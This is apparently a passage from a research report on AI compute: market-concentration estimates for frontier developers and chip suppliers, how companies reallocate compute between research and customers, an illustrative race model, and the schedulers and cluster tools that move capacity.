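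The argument for counting only frontier developers is that only they can serve customers who want the most capable models. Chips that recommend videos on Instagram don't give those customers an alternative to OpenAI, and neither does a small developer with a few thousand chips, at least if the best models continue to require large training runs. On this view, the other 62% of the world's compute is irrelevant to competition between frontier developers.

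The case for measuring developers' compute against the world market is roughly that they can buy more from it, as carmakers can buy steel. Developers compete with everyone else for the same chips and data centres, and they expand by taking capacity that would otherwise go to other users. Prices also suggest that the supply is shared. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. If frontier developers had a separate supply of compute, their purchases would not push up rents for the whole industry.

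That evidence supports a broad definition of the market for compute as an input. It doesn't show how many companies compete to sell frontier models, where revenue or customers would be a more natural basis for shares. The HHI of 2,220 covers only a group already chosen as rivals, so it is useful for tracking the balance of resources within that group but is weak evidence that the group controls compute.

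A third possible market would include only compute for rent, with the cloud companies as sellers. This market may matter most to a new developer that owns no chips. Nobody can calculate its HHI from public data, because the hyperscalers don't publish how they divide their chips between outside customers and their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls even the order of their main uses "quite unclear".

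The guidelines offer a count of significant competitors as a cruder alternative when shares are hard to measure. Counting frontier developers avoids the uncertain chip estimates, but someone still has to decide which developers are significant.

### Ownership, idle deliveries and uncertain estimates

Counting compute by owner instead of by user gives an intermediate result. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's estimates: about 5 million H100e for Google (25%), 3.5 million for Microsoft (17.5%), 2.5 million for Amazon (12.5%), 2.25 million for Meta (11.25%) and 1 million for Oracle (5%). The percentages are shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide. The squares of these five percentages add up to about 1,240.

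Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings this to about 1,265, and the many smaller owners cannot add much. Under the 1982 guidelines, a market between 1,000 and 1,800 was moderately concentrated. Worldwide, ownership of compute is therefore clearly more concentrated than its use, mainly because a few large owners rent chips to many customers.

Counting only running chips leaves out those that have left the factory but are not yet in use. If every owner's chips wait equally long before they run, this shrinks all fleets in roughly the same proportion, and the shares stay about the same. Google would have 4 million of 16 million running H100e, still 25%. In Epoch AI's more detailed model, however, Google has only 3.42 million running, or 21% of the same total, which lowers its contribution to the HHI from 625 to 457 points.

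Dividing running chips by sold chips would wrongly reduce the five developers' contribution from 325 points to 208. A longer installation delay would raise the contribution. If only 12 million H100e were running, it would be between 500 and 580 points, depending on how much the delay also reduced Google's and Meta's fleets.

The choice of market affects the HHI more than the uncertainty in the developer estimates does. With each developer anywhere inside its 90% interval, the HHI of the five alone lies between about 2,060 and 2,810, always above 1,800. The highest value requires DeepMind to be at the top of its range and all the others at the bottom, which is unlikely. In the world market of 16 million, the five contribute between 155 and 680 points, far below 1,800.

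Some errors also cancel out in estimates of shares. Epoch AI points out that an overestimate of Nvidia's total sales inflates the estimated fleets of all Nvidia's customers together, so their shares hardly change.

### What a share cannot measure

A share of global compute gives little indication of how much compute can be used on a single task. Epoch AI's data-centre project covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to *AI data centers*, an average of about 0.5% per site. Even Amazon's Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had only about 3% of running compute at the end of 2025. An HHI calculated across individual sites would be close to zero, even though a handful of these sites can host training runs that no other site could.

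The size of the largest site is a better measure for that purpose. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. Google's Papillion site was the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 passed it in September with 100,000 and reached 200,000 in February 2025, and New Carlisle took the lead that June with 300,000. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have also held the lead, and by November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2. For comparison, a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

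Another measure is how much compute one decision-maker can direct at one job. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only about 900,000 were for R&D, and its largest Stargate site had held 250,000 a few months earlier. The relevant number could be the total if the job can run across many sites and customers can wait, the R&D share if it can run across many sites but customers can't wait, or the largest site if the job has to run in one place.

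Google's management controls more compute than DeepMind's share. Google ran 2.3 million H100e for its own purposes, more than OpenAI's entire fleet. Counting whole companies instead of laboratories raises the HHI of the five only from 2,220 to about 2,290, but it puts Google clearly in first place and Meta level with OpenAI. That change in order matters far more than the 70-point rise when the question is who could assemble the most compute.

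Spare capacity is harder to observe. A developer with idle chips can start new work at once, while one using every chip must first stop something else. No public dataset records how busy each fleet is, but deals give occasional hints. The Colossus 1 lease covered the equivalent of about 45% of SpaceXAI's December fleet. Either SpaceXAI had considerable spare capacity as Colossus 2 grew, or it valued the rent more than the chips. It may have had the most spare capacity of any large developer, despite having the smallest share of compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its cloud spending in 2025, which suggests that it had very little spare capacity.

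### Dependence on the same suppliers

The five developers get their hardware from very few companies. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the last quarter of 2025, according to estimates in Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Nvidia's share was 65.5%, and the HHI of these five designers is about 4,820, more than twice that of the five developers.

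Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Google and Amazon have mostly installed their chips in their own data centres, so a company that wanted to buy hardware had fewer suppliers to choose from than the full list. Excluding those two, Nvidia had 89% of the remaining shipments and the HHI was about 8,000. Developers could still rent TPUs from Google, and Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

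Google's shipments have grown rapidly since, reaching 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Total shipments have also grown, by about 2.5 times a year. If that trend held, the total that quarter was around 9 million and Google's share was about 22%, the same as in late 2025.

Further up the supply chain there is even less choice. A developer that switches from Nvidia chips to TPUs still depends on TSMC, which makes both. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, comes from three companies, so the HHI of that market is at least 3,333. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of some of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so the HHI of the market for those machines is 10,000.

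Vipra and Myers West (2023) argue that one company or a small handful dominates key points in the supply chain. Their study, *Computational Power and AI*, was written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. Scarcity gives the dominant companies power over prices and access. New developers must reach agreements with these companies before they can build anything, and cloud providers can use their power to tie customers to their own services. The shortage also affects the largest companies. Microsoft, for example, had begun to list the availability of AI chips as a risk in its annual reports.

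Vipra and Myers West argue that giving researchers and small companies more access to compute, as governments often propose, does not change who controls the supply. They say an early plan for a public American research facility would have amounted to contracts with the large cloud companies. They point instead to older rules for critical infrastructure, such as a duty to treat all customers alike.

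The opposing argument is that five well-funded rivals are not a monopoly, especially when their order keeps changing. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's median estimates put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and Meta ahead of Anthropic. A year later, the estimates had both pairs in the opposite order, but the intervals overlap so much that neither change is certain. The HHI of the five barely changed, from about 2,190 in 2024 to 2,220 in 2025, so it does not reflect these possible changes in order.

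The cloud market has also opened up somewhat since 2023. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX to Amazon and Google. This makes it harder for any one cloud company to lock in such customers. Small developers have much less bargaining power, so the AI Now argument still mostly applies to them.

The rivals are not fully independent, though, because Google and SpaceX rent compute to Anthropic while competing with it. The rankings also cover the same five developers in both years, so they show changes within the group but not whether a newcomer could enter it.

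Competition between developers does not weaken TSMC's hold on manufacturing. TSMC and Nvidia mostly have power over who gets the next chips and at what price, and neither decides what a chip runs once it is installed. Nvidia has reasons to use its power carefully, since five customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue and two of them already have their own chips.

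## What it means to reallocate compute

Reallocating compute means moving existing capacity from one use or user to another, so the total stays the same. Growth adds chips, which a company can give to one use without taking any from the others. Both can change the share of compute each use gets, and readers can rarely tell from published shares which one happened.

### Shares that change when no machine moves

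Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e and uses 60% of them to serve customers. Over a year, it triples its fleet and gives every new chip to research. Inference falls to 20% of the total, but the same 600,000 H100e still serve customers and the developer has not reassigned any existing chips.

If a use has a share *p* of a fleet of size *F*, and the fleet grows by a factor *g*, growth alone can reduce the share to *p*/*g*. If the new share *q* is lower than that, the use must have lost at least *F* × (*p* − *gq*) in compute. For example, if the developer's fleet had grown only to 1.5 million H100e and the inference share had fallen to 30%, inference would have had 450,000 H100e, down from 600,000. The developer would have had to move or retire at least 150,000.

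Fleets have grown so fast that this test seldom detects reallocation. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half in 2025, but OpenAI's total compute grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW over the year. Half of the year-end total is 0.95 GW, so R&D capacity would have grown by more than 50% even if R&D had used all of OpenAI's compute at the start of the year.

OpenAI reallocated compute in 2025, although the annual figures don't show it. When its new image generator became hugely popular in March, the company didn't have enough capacity to run it. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that OpenAI had decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. This is clear evidence of reallocation because he named the use that lost the compute. He didn't say how many chips were moved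 or for how long, and he was making a public case for more data centres at the time.

Microsoft's results contain examples of both reallocation and growth in capacity. Azure's revenue grew by 39% in the last quarter of 2025. On its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) attributed part of this to efficiency gains that let it "reallocate some capacity to Azure". Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said revenue growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. That choice concerned new chips, so it was not reallocation. In July, Microsoft (2026) again credited efficiency gains, along with faster delivery of new capacity, which counts as growth rather than reallocation.

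Efficiency gains can free machines without reducing service. Microsoft reported a 50% increase in throughput for the OpenAI models behind its Copilot assistants. If demand stayed constant, Microsoft could do the same work with two-thirds of the machines and reallocate the other third, but rising demand for Copilot probably absorbed some of the gain.

A developer's estimated compute can also change because of how it is counted. SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI will probably count Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's from now on. That would raise SpaceXAI's estimate even if every chip kept running the same workloads.

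### Within a developer, within a parent company and between companies

A developer can move compute between research and serving customers, or from one research project to another. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams at Google in a note that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back, and he left for OpenAI shortly after the note.

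A developer has reallocated compute only once its chips are running different work, so a promise alone does not count. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. It got far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

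Research and serving customers can involve identical computation, so the line between them depends on the purpose of the work. Microsoft, for example, planned to use its Maia 200 chip both to answer Copilot requests and to generate training data for its own research team. Both jobs run a trained model, so a chip should lose little performance when it switches between them. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, has even suggested that people stop talking about training versus inference. According to Muppidi in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, he explained that OpenAI's models are now in training almost constantly. Developers must still choose between research and serving customers, because a chip that is busy with one can't do the other at the same time.

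At Google, Microsoft and Meta, capacity can also move between divisions of the parent company. Google's search and cloud businesses compete with DeepMind for TPUs, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Top management can decide which division gets the chips without a contract between the divisions, but the company may have promised some of them to outside customers. Microsoft says it has sold the GPUs in some of its largest contracts for their entire useful life. It can't give those to its own researchers unless the customer agrees.

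Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that DeepMind has enough compute. Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue* presents this as reserving capacity for research, which Google could do just by sending DeepMind more of the new chips. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. Google probably did this mostly by holding back Cloud's growth, and took few running machines away from it.

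Moving compute between companies requires an agreement, usually a lease. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest large example. The lease expanded Anthropic's fleet, but for the industry as a whole it was reallocation, because the chips already existed and SpaceXAI had been using them.

SpaceX's later agreement to rent 110,000 chips to Google is harder to classify. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow by about 0.7 million H100e between mid-2026 and early 2027, so SpaceX could supply at least part of Google's share from new chips.

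### A model with two developers

A simple model can show how these moves affect a race between two developers. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each developer's capacity consists of blocks, such as the chips that serve customers or the chips it can rent, and each block has four properties:

- *C* is its size in H100e.
- *s* is the share of it that the developer can release for the new task.
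- *t* is the switching time in days, counted from the decision to move it.
- *u* is its usefulness on the new task, where 1 means that it does as much work as its rating implies.

The compute delivered by day *T* is

*W*(*T*) = Σ *s* × *C* × *u* × (*T* − *t*)

where the sum covers all blocks with *T* greater than *t*. The result is in H100e-days, and one H100e-day is the work of one fully useful H100e in a day.

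Suppose two developers decide on the same day to start the same project. Developer A can free up many chips from its own fleet. Developer B can free up fewer but finds other chips to rent.

| Block | Released, *s* × *C* | Switching time | Usefulness | Work per day once running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own chips | 150,000 H100e | 3 days | 0.8 | 120,000 H100e-days |
| B's own chips | 60,000 H100e | 3 days | 0.8 | 48,000 H100e-days |
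| B's rented chips | 150,000 H100e | 60 days | 0.9 | 135,000 H100e-days |

The rented chips are more useful because B can choose hardware that suits the project. By day 60, A has delivered 120,000 × 57 = 6.84 million H100e-days and B has delivered 48,000 × 57 = 2.74 million. A leads by 4.1 million H100e-days, about 70% of a job the size of Grok 4's training run at the full 16-bit rate.

From then on, B delivers 183,000 H100e-days per day and A delivers 120,000, so the gap between their cumulative totals shrinks by 63,000 a day. B's total passes A's after another 65 days, on about day 125.

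Whether A's lead matters depends on the size of the project. If it needs 5 million H100e-days, A finishes on day 45 and B on day 72. If it needs 15 million, B finishes on day 127 and A on day 128.

Changing only the date when B's rented chips start work gives these results:

| B's rented chips start | A's largest lead, H100e-days | B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 0.8 million | Day 27 |
| Day 30 | 1.9 million | Day 61 |
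| Day 60 | 4.1 million | Day 125 |
| Day 90 | 6.3 million | Day 189 |
| Day 180 | 12.7 million | Day 382 |
| Never | 26.1 million after a year, still growing | Never |

Each extra day of rental delay adds 72,000 H100e-days to A's largest lead, and B takes just over two days longer to catch up. The time the developers take to switch their own chips has less effect here. If both needed ten days instead of three, A's lead on day 60 would fall only from 4.1 million to 3.6 million H100e-days.

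If B can't rent at all, A has done 2.5 times as much work as B on every date after day 3. Both switch in three days, so A's whole advantage comes from having more chips it can release.

A's lead also depends on how much B rents. B needs 80,000 H100e at a usefulness of 0.9 to match A's daily output. If B rented exactly that many from day 60, A's lead would stay at 4.1 million H100e-days indefinitely, and if B rented fewer, the lead would keep growing.

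The formula adds blocks together as if their location didn't matter, which is reasonable for experiments but not for a training run that has to stay on one cluster. It also assumes that each block starts all at once. Splitting a block into smaller ones with different switching times would correct this.

It also ignores what each developer gives up by reallocating compute. By day 125, A has withdrawn 18.75 million H100e-days from whatever its chips did before, perhaps by limiting customers' use of its models. B has withdrawn only 7.5 million, but it also has to pay rent. At the price Google agreed with SpaceX, $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, B's 150,000 would cost roughly $490 million a month. A developer with enough chips to take a lead could still decide that the lead isn't worth the lost business.

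### Which quantities outsiders can see

Outsiders can estimate the size of a fleet reasonably well. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, the upper bound of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 1.75 times the lower bound. How a fleet is divided is less clear. Google, for example, hasn't said whether the half that serves its cloud business is half of its power, spending or computing capacity.

The share that a developer can release is mostly secret, and it may be the most uncertain number in the model. OpenAI had roughly 840,000 H100e outside R&D at the end of 2025. Freeing 150,000 of them, as developer A does, would mean releasing about 18%. That might be easy if many of the chips were idle at night, or very disruptive if customers were already waiting. To estimate the share, an outsider would need to know how busy the chips were, what OpenAI had promised its customers and how far it would let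 service worsen.

Companies sometimes confirm such trade-offs but do not say how large they are. Pichai, for example, did not disclose how much cloud revenue Google forgoes. Even with that figure, converting revenue into capacity would require a price per chip.

Companies also keep their internal switching times private, apart from occasional remarks by executives. Rentals leave more evidence, because the owner, the customer or both may have to report them to investors. Epoch AI inferred from CoreWeave's accounts that one of Meta's large rentals was running at no more than about a third of its full rate in early 2026. This evidence usually appears months after the chips come into use.

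Outsiders can partly observe usefulness. Public benchmarks measure how well a chip runs openly available models, but frontier developers keep their own models and software secret. Microsoft describes its fleet as "fungible" across all stages of AI work, from initial model training onwards. That suggests a usefulness fairly close to 1, but the company gives no figure to verify this.

Secrecy can lengthen a lead, because a rival can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. In the example, both developers decide on the same day. If B instead learns of A's project 20 days after A decides and then takes the same steps, its own chips start on day 23 and its rented ones on day 80. A's largest lead rises from 4.1 million to 6.5 million H100e-days, and B catches up on about day 183, 58 days later than before.

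## Moving capacity within one company

A company with operational control of its chips can move them from one job to another without outside permission. Large operators do this many times a day with a scheduler, a program that matches waiting jobs to free machines. Managers can shift compute from customers to research, or from one team to another, mostly by changing the scheduler's rules.

### Shared pools, quotas and pre-emption

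A scheduler is most useful when many teams share one pool of machines, because chips that one team isn't using can run another team's jobs. Google's Borg scheduler, which the company described publicly in 2015, runs services for users and background work on the same machines and gives every job a priority. When a high-priority job needs room, Borg stops lower-priority ones, which is called pre-emption.

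Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ModelLess* that Borg and similar systems treat a job as either running or evicted. This is a problem for AI work because a large model takes a long time to set up again. Microsoft designed Singularity, which it described in 2022, to pause a training job, move it to other machines and resume it there without changing the job's code.

Meta's account is more detailed. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler for all of Meta's machine-learning training, which at the time covered tens of thousands of GPUs in data centres around the world. Each team has a quota at each priority level, and Meta guarantees that jobs within the quota will start within a certain time. A team that has used up its quota can still submit jobs. These keep the clusters full, but they run at the lowest priority and only until a higher-priority job needs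 the machines.

A new high-priority job therefore almost always has to displace running jobs. Schedulers in several regions each work out which jobs they would have to stop, and MAST picks the best of these plans. The displaced jobs save their progress and go back to the queue. The new job then gets all its machines at once, because a training job can't start with only some of them.

Under such rules, managers can move compute by changing quotas. A team that loses quota would keep its machines until others needed them, and then lose them job by job.

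Before Meta introduced MAST, engineers chose a region for each job themselves, and many chose the same ones. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had. With MAST, the ratio fell to 0.98, so the region had just enough GPUs for those jobs.

At Meta, moving the data took longer than moving the jobs. The company stored exabytes of training data, and its network between regions had about a tenth of the capacity of the network between data centres within a region. A job had to run where a copy of its data was already stored. One program revised the data's location daily, and another reassigned machines between training and other uses about every 30 minutes. Data location probably matters less for language models, because their training text is much smaller than the user records Meta describes.

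Many shared clusters have low utilisation, which *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) attributes more to fragmentation than to a shortage of chips. In its example, three servers have three, five and two free GPUs. A job that needs eight GPUs in one server can't start, even though ten are free in total. The paper's proposed scheduler places large jobs first and fills the gaps around them with single-GPU jobs.

Quotas can also leave chips idle if teams can't lend each other unused chips. *DeepShare* (2026) tests a system that adjusts quotas as demand changes. In a simulation of about 27,000 real jobs, the system kept GPUs 71% busy on average and cut waiting times by 46% compared with an earlier scheduler called Lucid. The physical test used only 16 GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a fleet of a million. But even this scheduler, which is designed to raise utilisation, left over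 a quarter of GPU capacity unused in the simulation, so a developer may be able to find some compute for a new project without stopping anything else.

### Stopping one job and starting another

A training job's state consists mainly of the model's parameters, the running averages used to adjust them, and the job's place in the training data. A saved copy of this state is called a checkpoint. Jobs already save checkpoints regularly in case a machine fails.

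If a scheduler stops a job without warning, the job loses all work since its last checkpoint. A job on 10,000 chips that saves every 30 minutes would lose 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 chip-hours. MAST avoids most of this loss by having a job save a checkpoint just before it stops, so the job loses only the time it takes to save its state and later reload it.

The freed chips may also need to form a new group. Google's TPUs have direct links to their neighbours, and a linked set that works on one job is called a slice. In the past, Anthropic had to create a pool of machines with exactly the right shape for each job, and creating the pool took 10 to 30 minutes. If one machine in a pool of 128 failed, Anthropic had to rebuild the whole pool. To get the most out of its TPUs, it ran a program called "maximizer" that deleted and rebuilt pools for hours.

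Google has since changed the system so that optical switches can connect or separate blocks of 64 chips without moving the machines. Forming a slice now takes 20 to 60 seconds, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a summary of a talk about Anthropic's use of the system. In a live demonstration, the system joined 2,048 chips into one slice in 41 seconds. If the chips were TPUv7s, the slice was equivalent to about 4,700 H100e. Anthropic's own scheduler ranks the waiting jobs by priority and requests the slices.

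Google Cloud's documentation makes a smaller claim, that jobs start up to five times faster. Both claims can be true if jobs spend most of their remaining start-up time on other steps, such as loading a checkpoint. The documentation also says that a single block can run experiments and live inference side by side, so a company doesn't need separate hardware for each.

A chip that switches to inference needs the model's parameters in its memory. Starting a large model from scratch takes minutes because the server has to read the parameters from disk and prepare the software that runs the model. Shi and colleagues at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, measured over four minutes for the largest model they tested. Their system, ModelLess, keeps an idle model's parameters in the server's ordinary memory. It can then free the model's GPUs in about one second and load the model back onto them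 in about four seconds.

| Step | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Free the GPUs of an idle model, keeping its parameters in server memory | about 1 second | Shi and colleagues |
| Return that model to its GPUs | about 4 seconds | Shi and colleagues |
| Start a large model from nothing | over 4 minutes | Shi and colleagues |
| Connect TPUs into a slice | 20–60 seconds, previously 10–30 minutes | ZenML |
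| Reassign machines between training and other uses | about every 30 minutes | Choudhury and colleagues |
| Revise the location of training data | daily | Choudhury and colleagues |

These times come from different companies and mostly from small groups of chips, so their sum would not be a reliable total for 100,000 chips. But they suggest that the technical steps take minutes or hours when the software and data are ready. In the earlier example, developers A and B needed three days to switch their own chips. Most of that time would therefore go to decisions and preparation.

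### Filling the quiet hours

Customer use of AI models varies by hour, and a developer needs enough chips for the busiest hours. If the peak requires *P* chips and average demand is a fraction *a* of the peak, then (1 − *a*) × *P* chips are idle on average. If average demand on OpenAI's roughly 840,000 H100e outside R&D was 80% of the peak (an invented figure), about 170,000 would have been idle on average.

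When customer demand falls, a developer can use the idle chips for work that can wait. Some of this work is for customers who accept an answer hours later, usually at a lower price. Researchers can also run experiments or have a model produce the practice answers it then learns from, a step called rollout. When demand rises again, the scheduler stops this work and returns the chips to serving customers.

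Shi and colleagues estimated how much GPU time Ant Group could lend in this way, using a week of requests to models running on 1,100 Nvidia H20s, a chip made for the Chinese market. If each model gave up its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request, other work could have used 38% of all GPU time. Setting a separate waiting period for each model would have raised this to 46%.

The result depends heavily on how fast a model can return to service. The next figures are for a fairly loose promise to customers, which limits only the median wait and the number of requests that time out. They don't subtract the time the borrowing job needs to load and leave.

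| Time for the model to return | Share of GPU time that could be lent |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 47.7% |
| 60 seconds | 42.5% |
| 240 seconds | 8% |

If the promise covers the average wait rather than the median, a return time of 60 seconds leaves only 18% to lend, because a few very long waits raise the average but not the median.

Borrowed chips suit only some kinds of work. Under the 60-second rule, customers' requests would reclaim each GPU about 99 times a day. Half of the idle periods last about a minute or less, but 59% of the idle time is in periods of over an hour. A large training run can't work this way because it needs all its chips together for weeks. Batch requests can run on borrowed chips, especially if the system pauses them instead of restarting them. In a four-hour test on one server, pausing let the borrowing model produce 22% more tokens. The median customer wait was about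 the same with either method, but the slowest 1% of customers waited 10 seconds or more for the first word.

The 38% is an upper bound even for Ant Group. Reaching it would require always having more work to fill the gaps and being able to fit large jobs onto scattered free GPUs. The figure also comes from little-used models, most of which initially received at most one request every 20 seconds. A service like ChatGPT gets requests all the time, so its chips are never all idle at once. The operator could free some at night, but probably a much smaller share than 38%.

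Ant Group also had about 3,000 similar GPUs that served no customers during the study. The company kept models loaded on them for later tests or in case it needed to go back to an older version. Lending these GPUs would not affect any customer's waiting time, but automatic health checks would keep reactivating the models unless engineers changed the checks.

Developers can also shift customer demand to off-peak hours. In March 2026, Anthropic temporarily doubled users' usage limits at off-peak times, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Anthropic was so short of compute that spring that its service often failed, but the offer suggests that it still had spare capacity at some times of day and preferred to give at least part of it to customers.

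### Why developers leave chips where they are

Customers soon notice when a developer takes too many chips away from them. Claude's programming interface, through which other companies' software uses the model, was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud providers typically manage 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The founder of the software company Retool told the *Wall Street Journal* that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

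Contracts often set standards for speed and reliability in advance. Shi and colleagues measure against two examples. The stricter one requires the median wait for the first word to stay below two seconds and the service to work 99.5% of the time. The looser one allows four seconds and about 95%. A developer that sells the stricter service has to keep more chips ready for it.

Operators also hold machines in reserve for failures. At Meta, one power failure could disable tens of thousands of machines, so the company spread each cluster over several parts of a region and kept spare machines in each cluster. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its other capacity might not make up for the loss of a large site, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. In an emergency, or in a race its managers considered important enough, a company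 could put its reserves to work almost at once, but it would then have none left for the next failure.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show $16.3 billion in revenue and $2.4 billion spent on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If the company moved $100 million of the compute it uses to serve customers to research, it could lose almost $700 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if it turned away its least profitable customers first.

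The main reason Anthropic doesn't give customers nearly all its compute, despite those numbers, is probably that today's revenue depends on earlier research. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the prospectus says that new models drive usage and revenue, so the company has to keep releasing them to stay competitive. How to trade research against revenue is therefore a matter of judgement, and people inside a company often disagree about it.

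At Anthropic, safety research also competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff, according to the company's prospectus. The company said safety work received 6% of its AI R&D compute in a sample week in July 2026. One week is little evidence of a lasting policy, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on safety overall.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

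OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went mostly to R&D. Press reports based on documents for investors put spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure, which brings training and research together to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. Without that adjustment, the share would be 69%.

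The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts. The inference figure may be too low. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports that inference cost $547 million in the first quarter, which would come to $2.2 billion over the year even without growth. But inference would have had to cost $5 billion to match R&D, so it is fairly safe to conclude that R&D cost more.

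A single finished model accounted for a small part of that R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low and high ends of these ranges gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion for the final training run, or 3% to 24% of the R&D budget. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. This makes R&D compute easier to reallocate, because a company can delay many small experiments without interrupting a training run that has already lasted for months.

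By 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference from August to December, more than twice the reported amount for all of 2024. This estimate assumes that inference costs rose in line with revenue during the year. R&D spending also grew, from $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, which is half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year.

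Anthropic's split moved in the opposite direction. In the prospectus it made public in October 2026, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not explain how it divides that compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to four kinds of chips in several companies' clouds. The software can move work only to chips suited to that work, but it gives Anthropic more options than a separate pool for each supplier would.

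The next table is based on the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates from the prospectus how Anthropic splits its compute.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
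| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share for paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |

The shares are upper limits. Including inference for free users raises the limits to 49% and 34%. Either way, inference took a clearly smaller share of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 than in 2025.

This doesn't show that Anthropic moved machines from customers to research. Total spending grew 3.8-fold, so growth alone could have reduced the customers' share from 44% to about 11% if all the new compute had gone to R&D. About a fifth of the added money went to serving paying customers, which more than doubled spending on them. Customers probably had more chips in 2026 than in 2025, unless the price of a chip-hour more than doubled.

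Half-yearly accounts can also hide short-term moves. If Anthropic switched chips from serving customers to research every night and back every morning, the totals would not show it. The phrase "shared resource" suggests that Anthropic can do this, and being able to reshape groups of TPUs within a minute makes it practical.

Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so its capacity does not rise and fall with demand. When it needs more at short notice, it pays a higher price for short-term rentals. This gives the company a strong reason to move work around within its existing fleet before looking for chips elsewhere.

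### Cases at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google cut the compute of one of Noam Shazeer's teams less than two years after he returned in 2024. The company has a formal process for such decisions, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* (article republished by Hindustan Times). Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated that long-term research received too little compute.

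Brin's interventions suggest that a powerful executive can make the decision much faster. None of the people said how many chips were moved or how long it took. The projects may have been small compared with Google's total compute, in which case the reports show more about power within the company than about how fast it can move chips.

Meta usually plans further ahead. By its own description, planning for AI training hardware starts with a plan for what its teams need. Managers weigh the expected returns and approve the plan before Meta orders servers and hands out the new capacity. This process takes at least as long as the hardware takes to arrive, so it is mainly a way to decide where new capacity goes.

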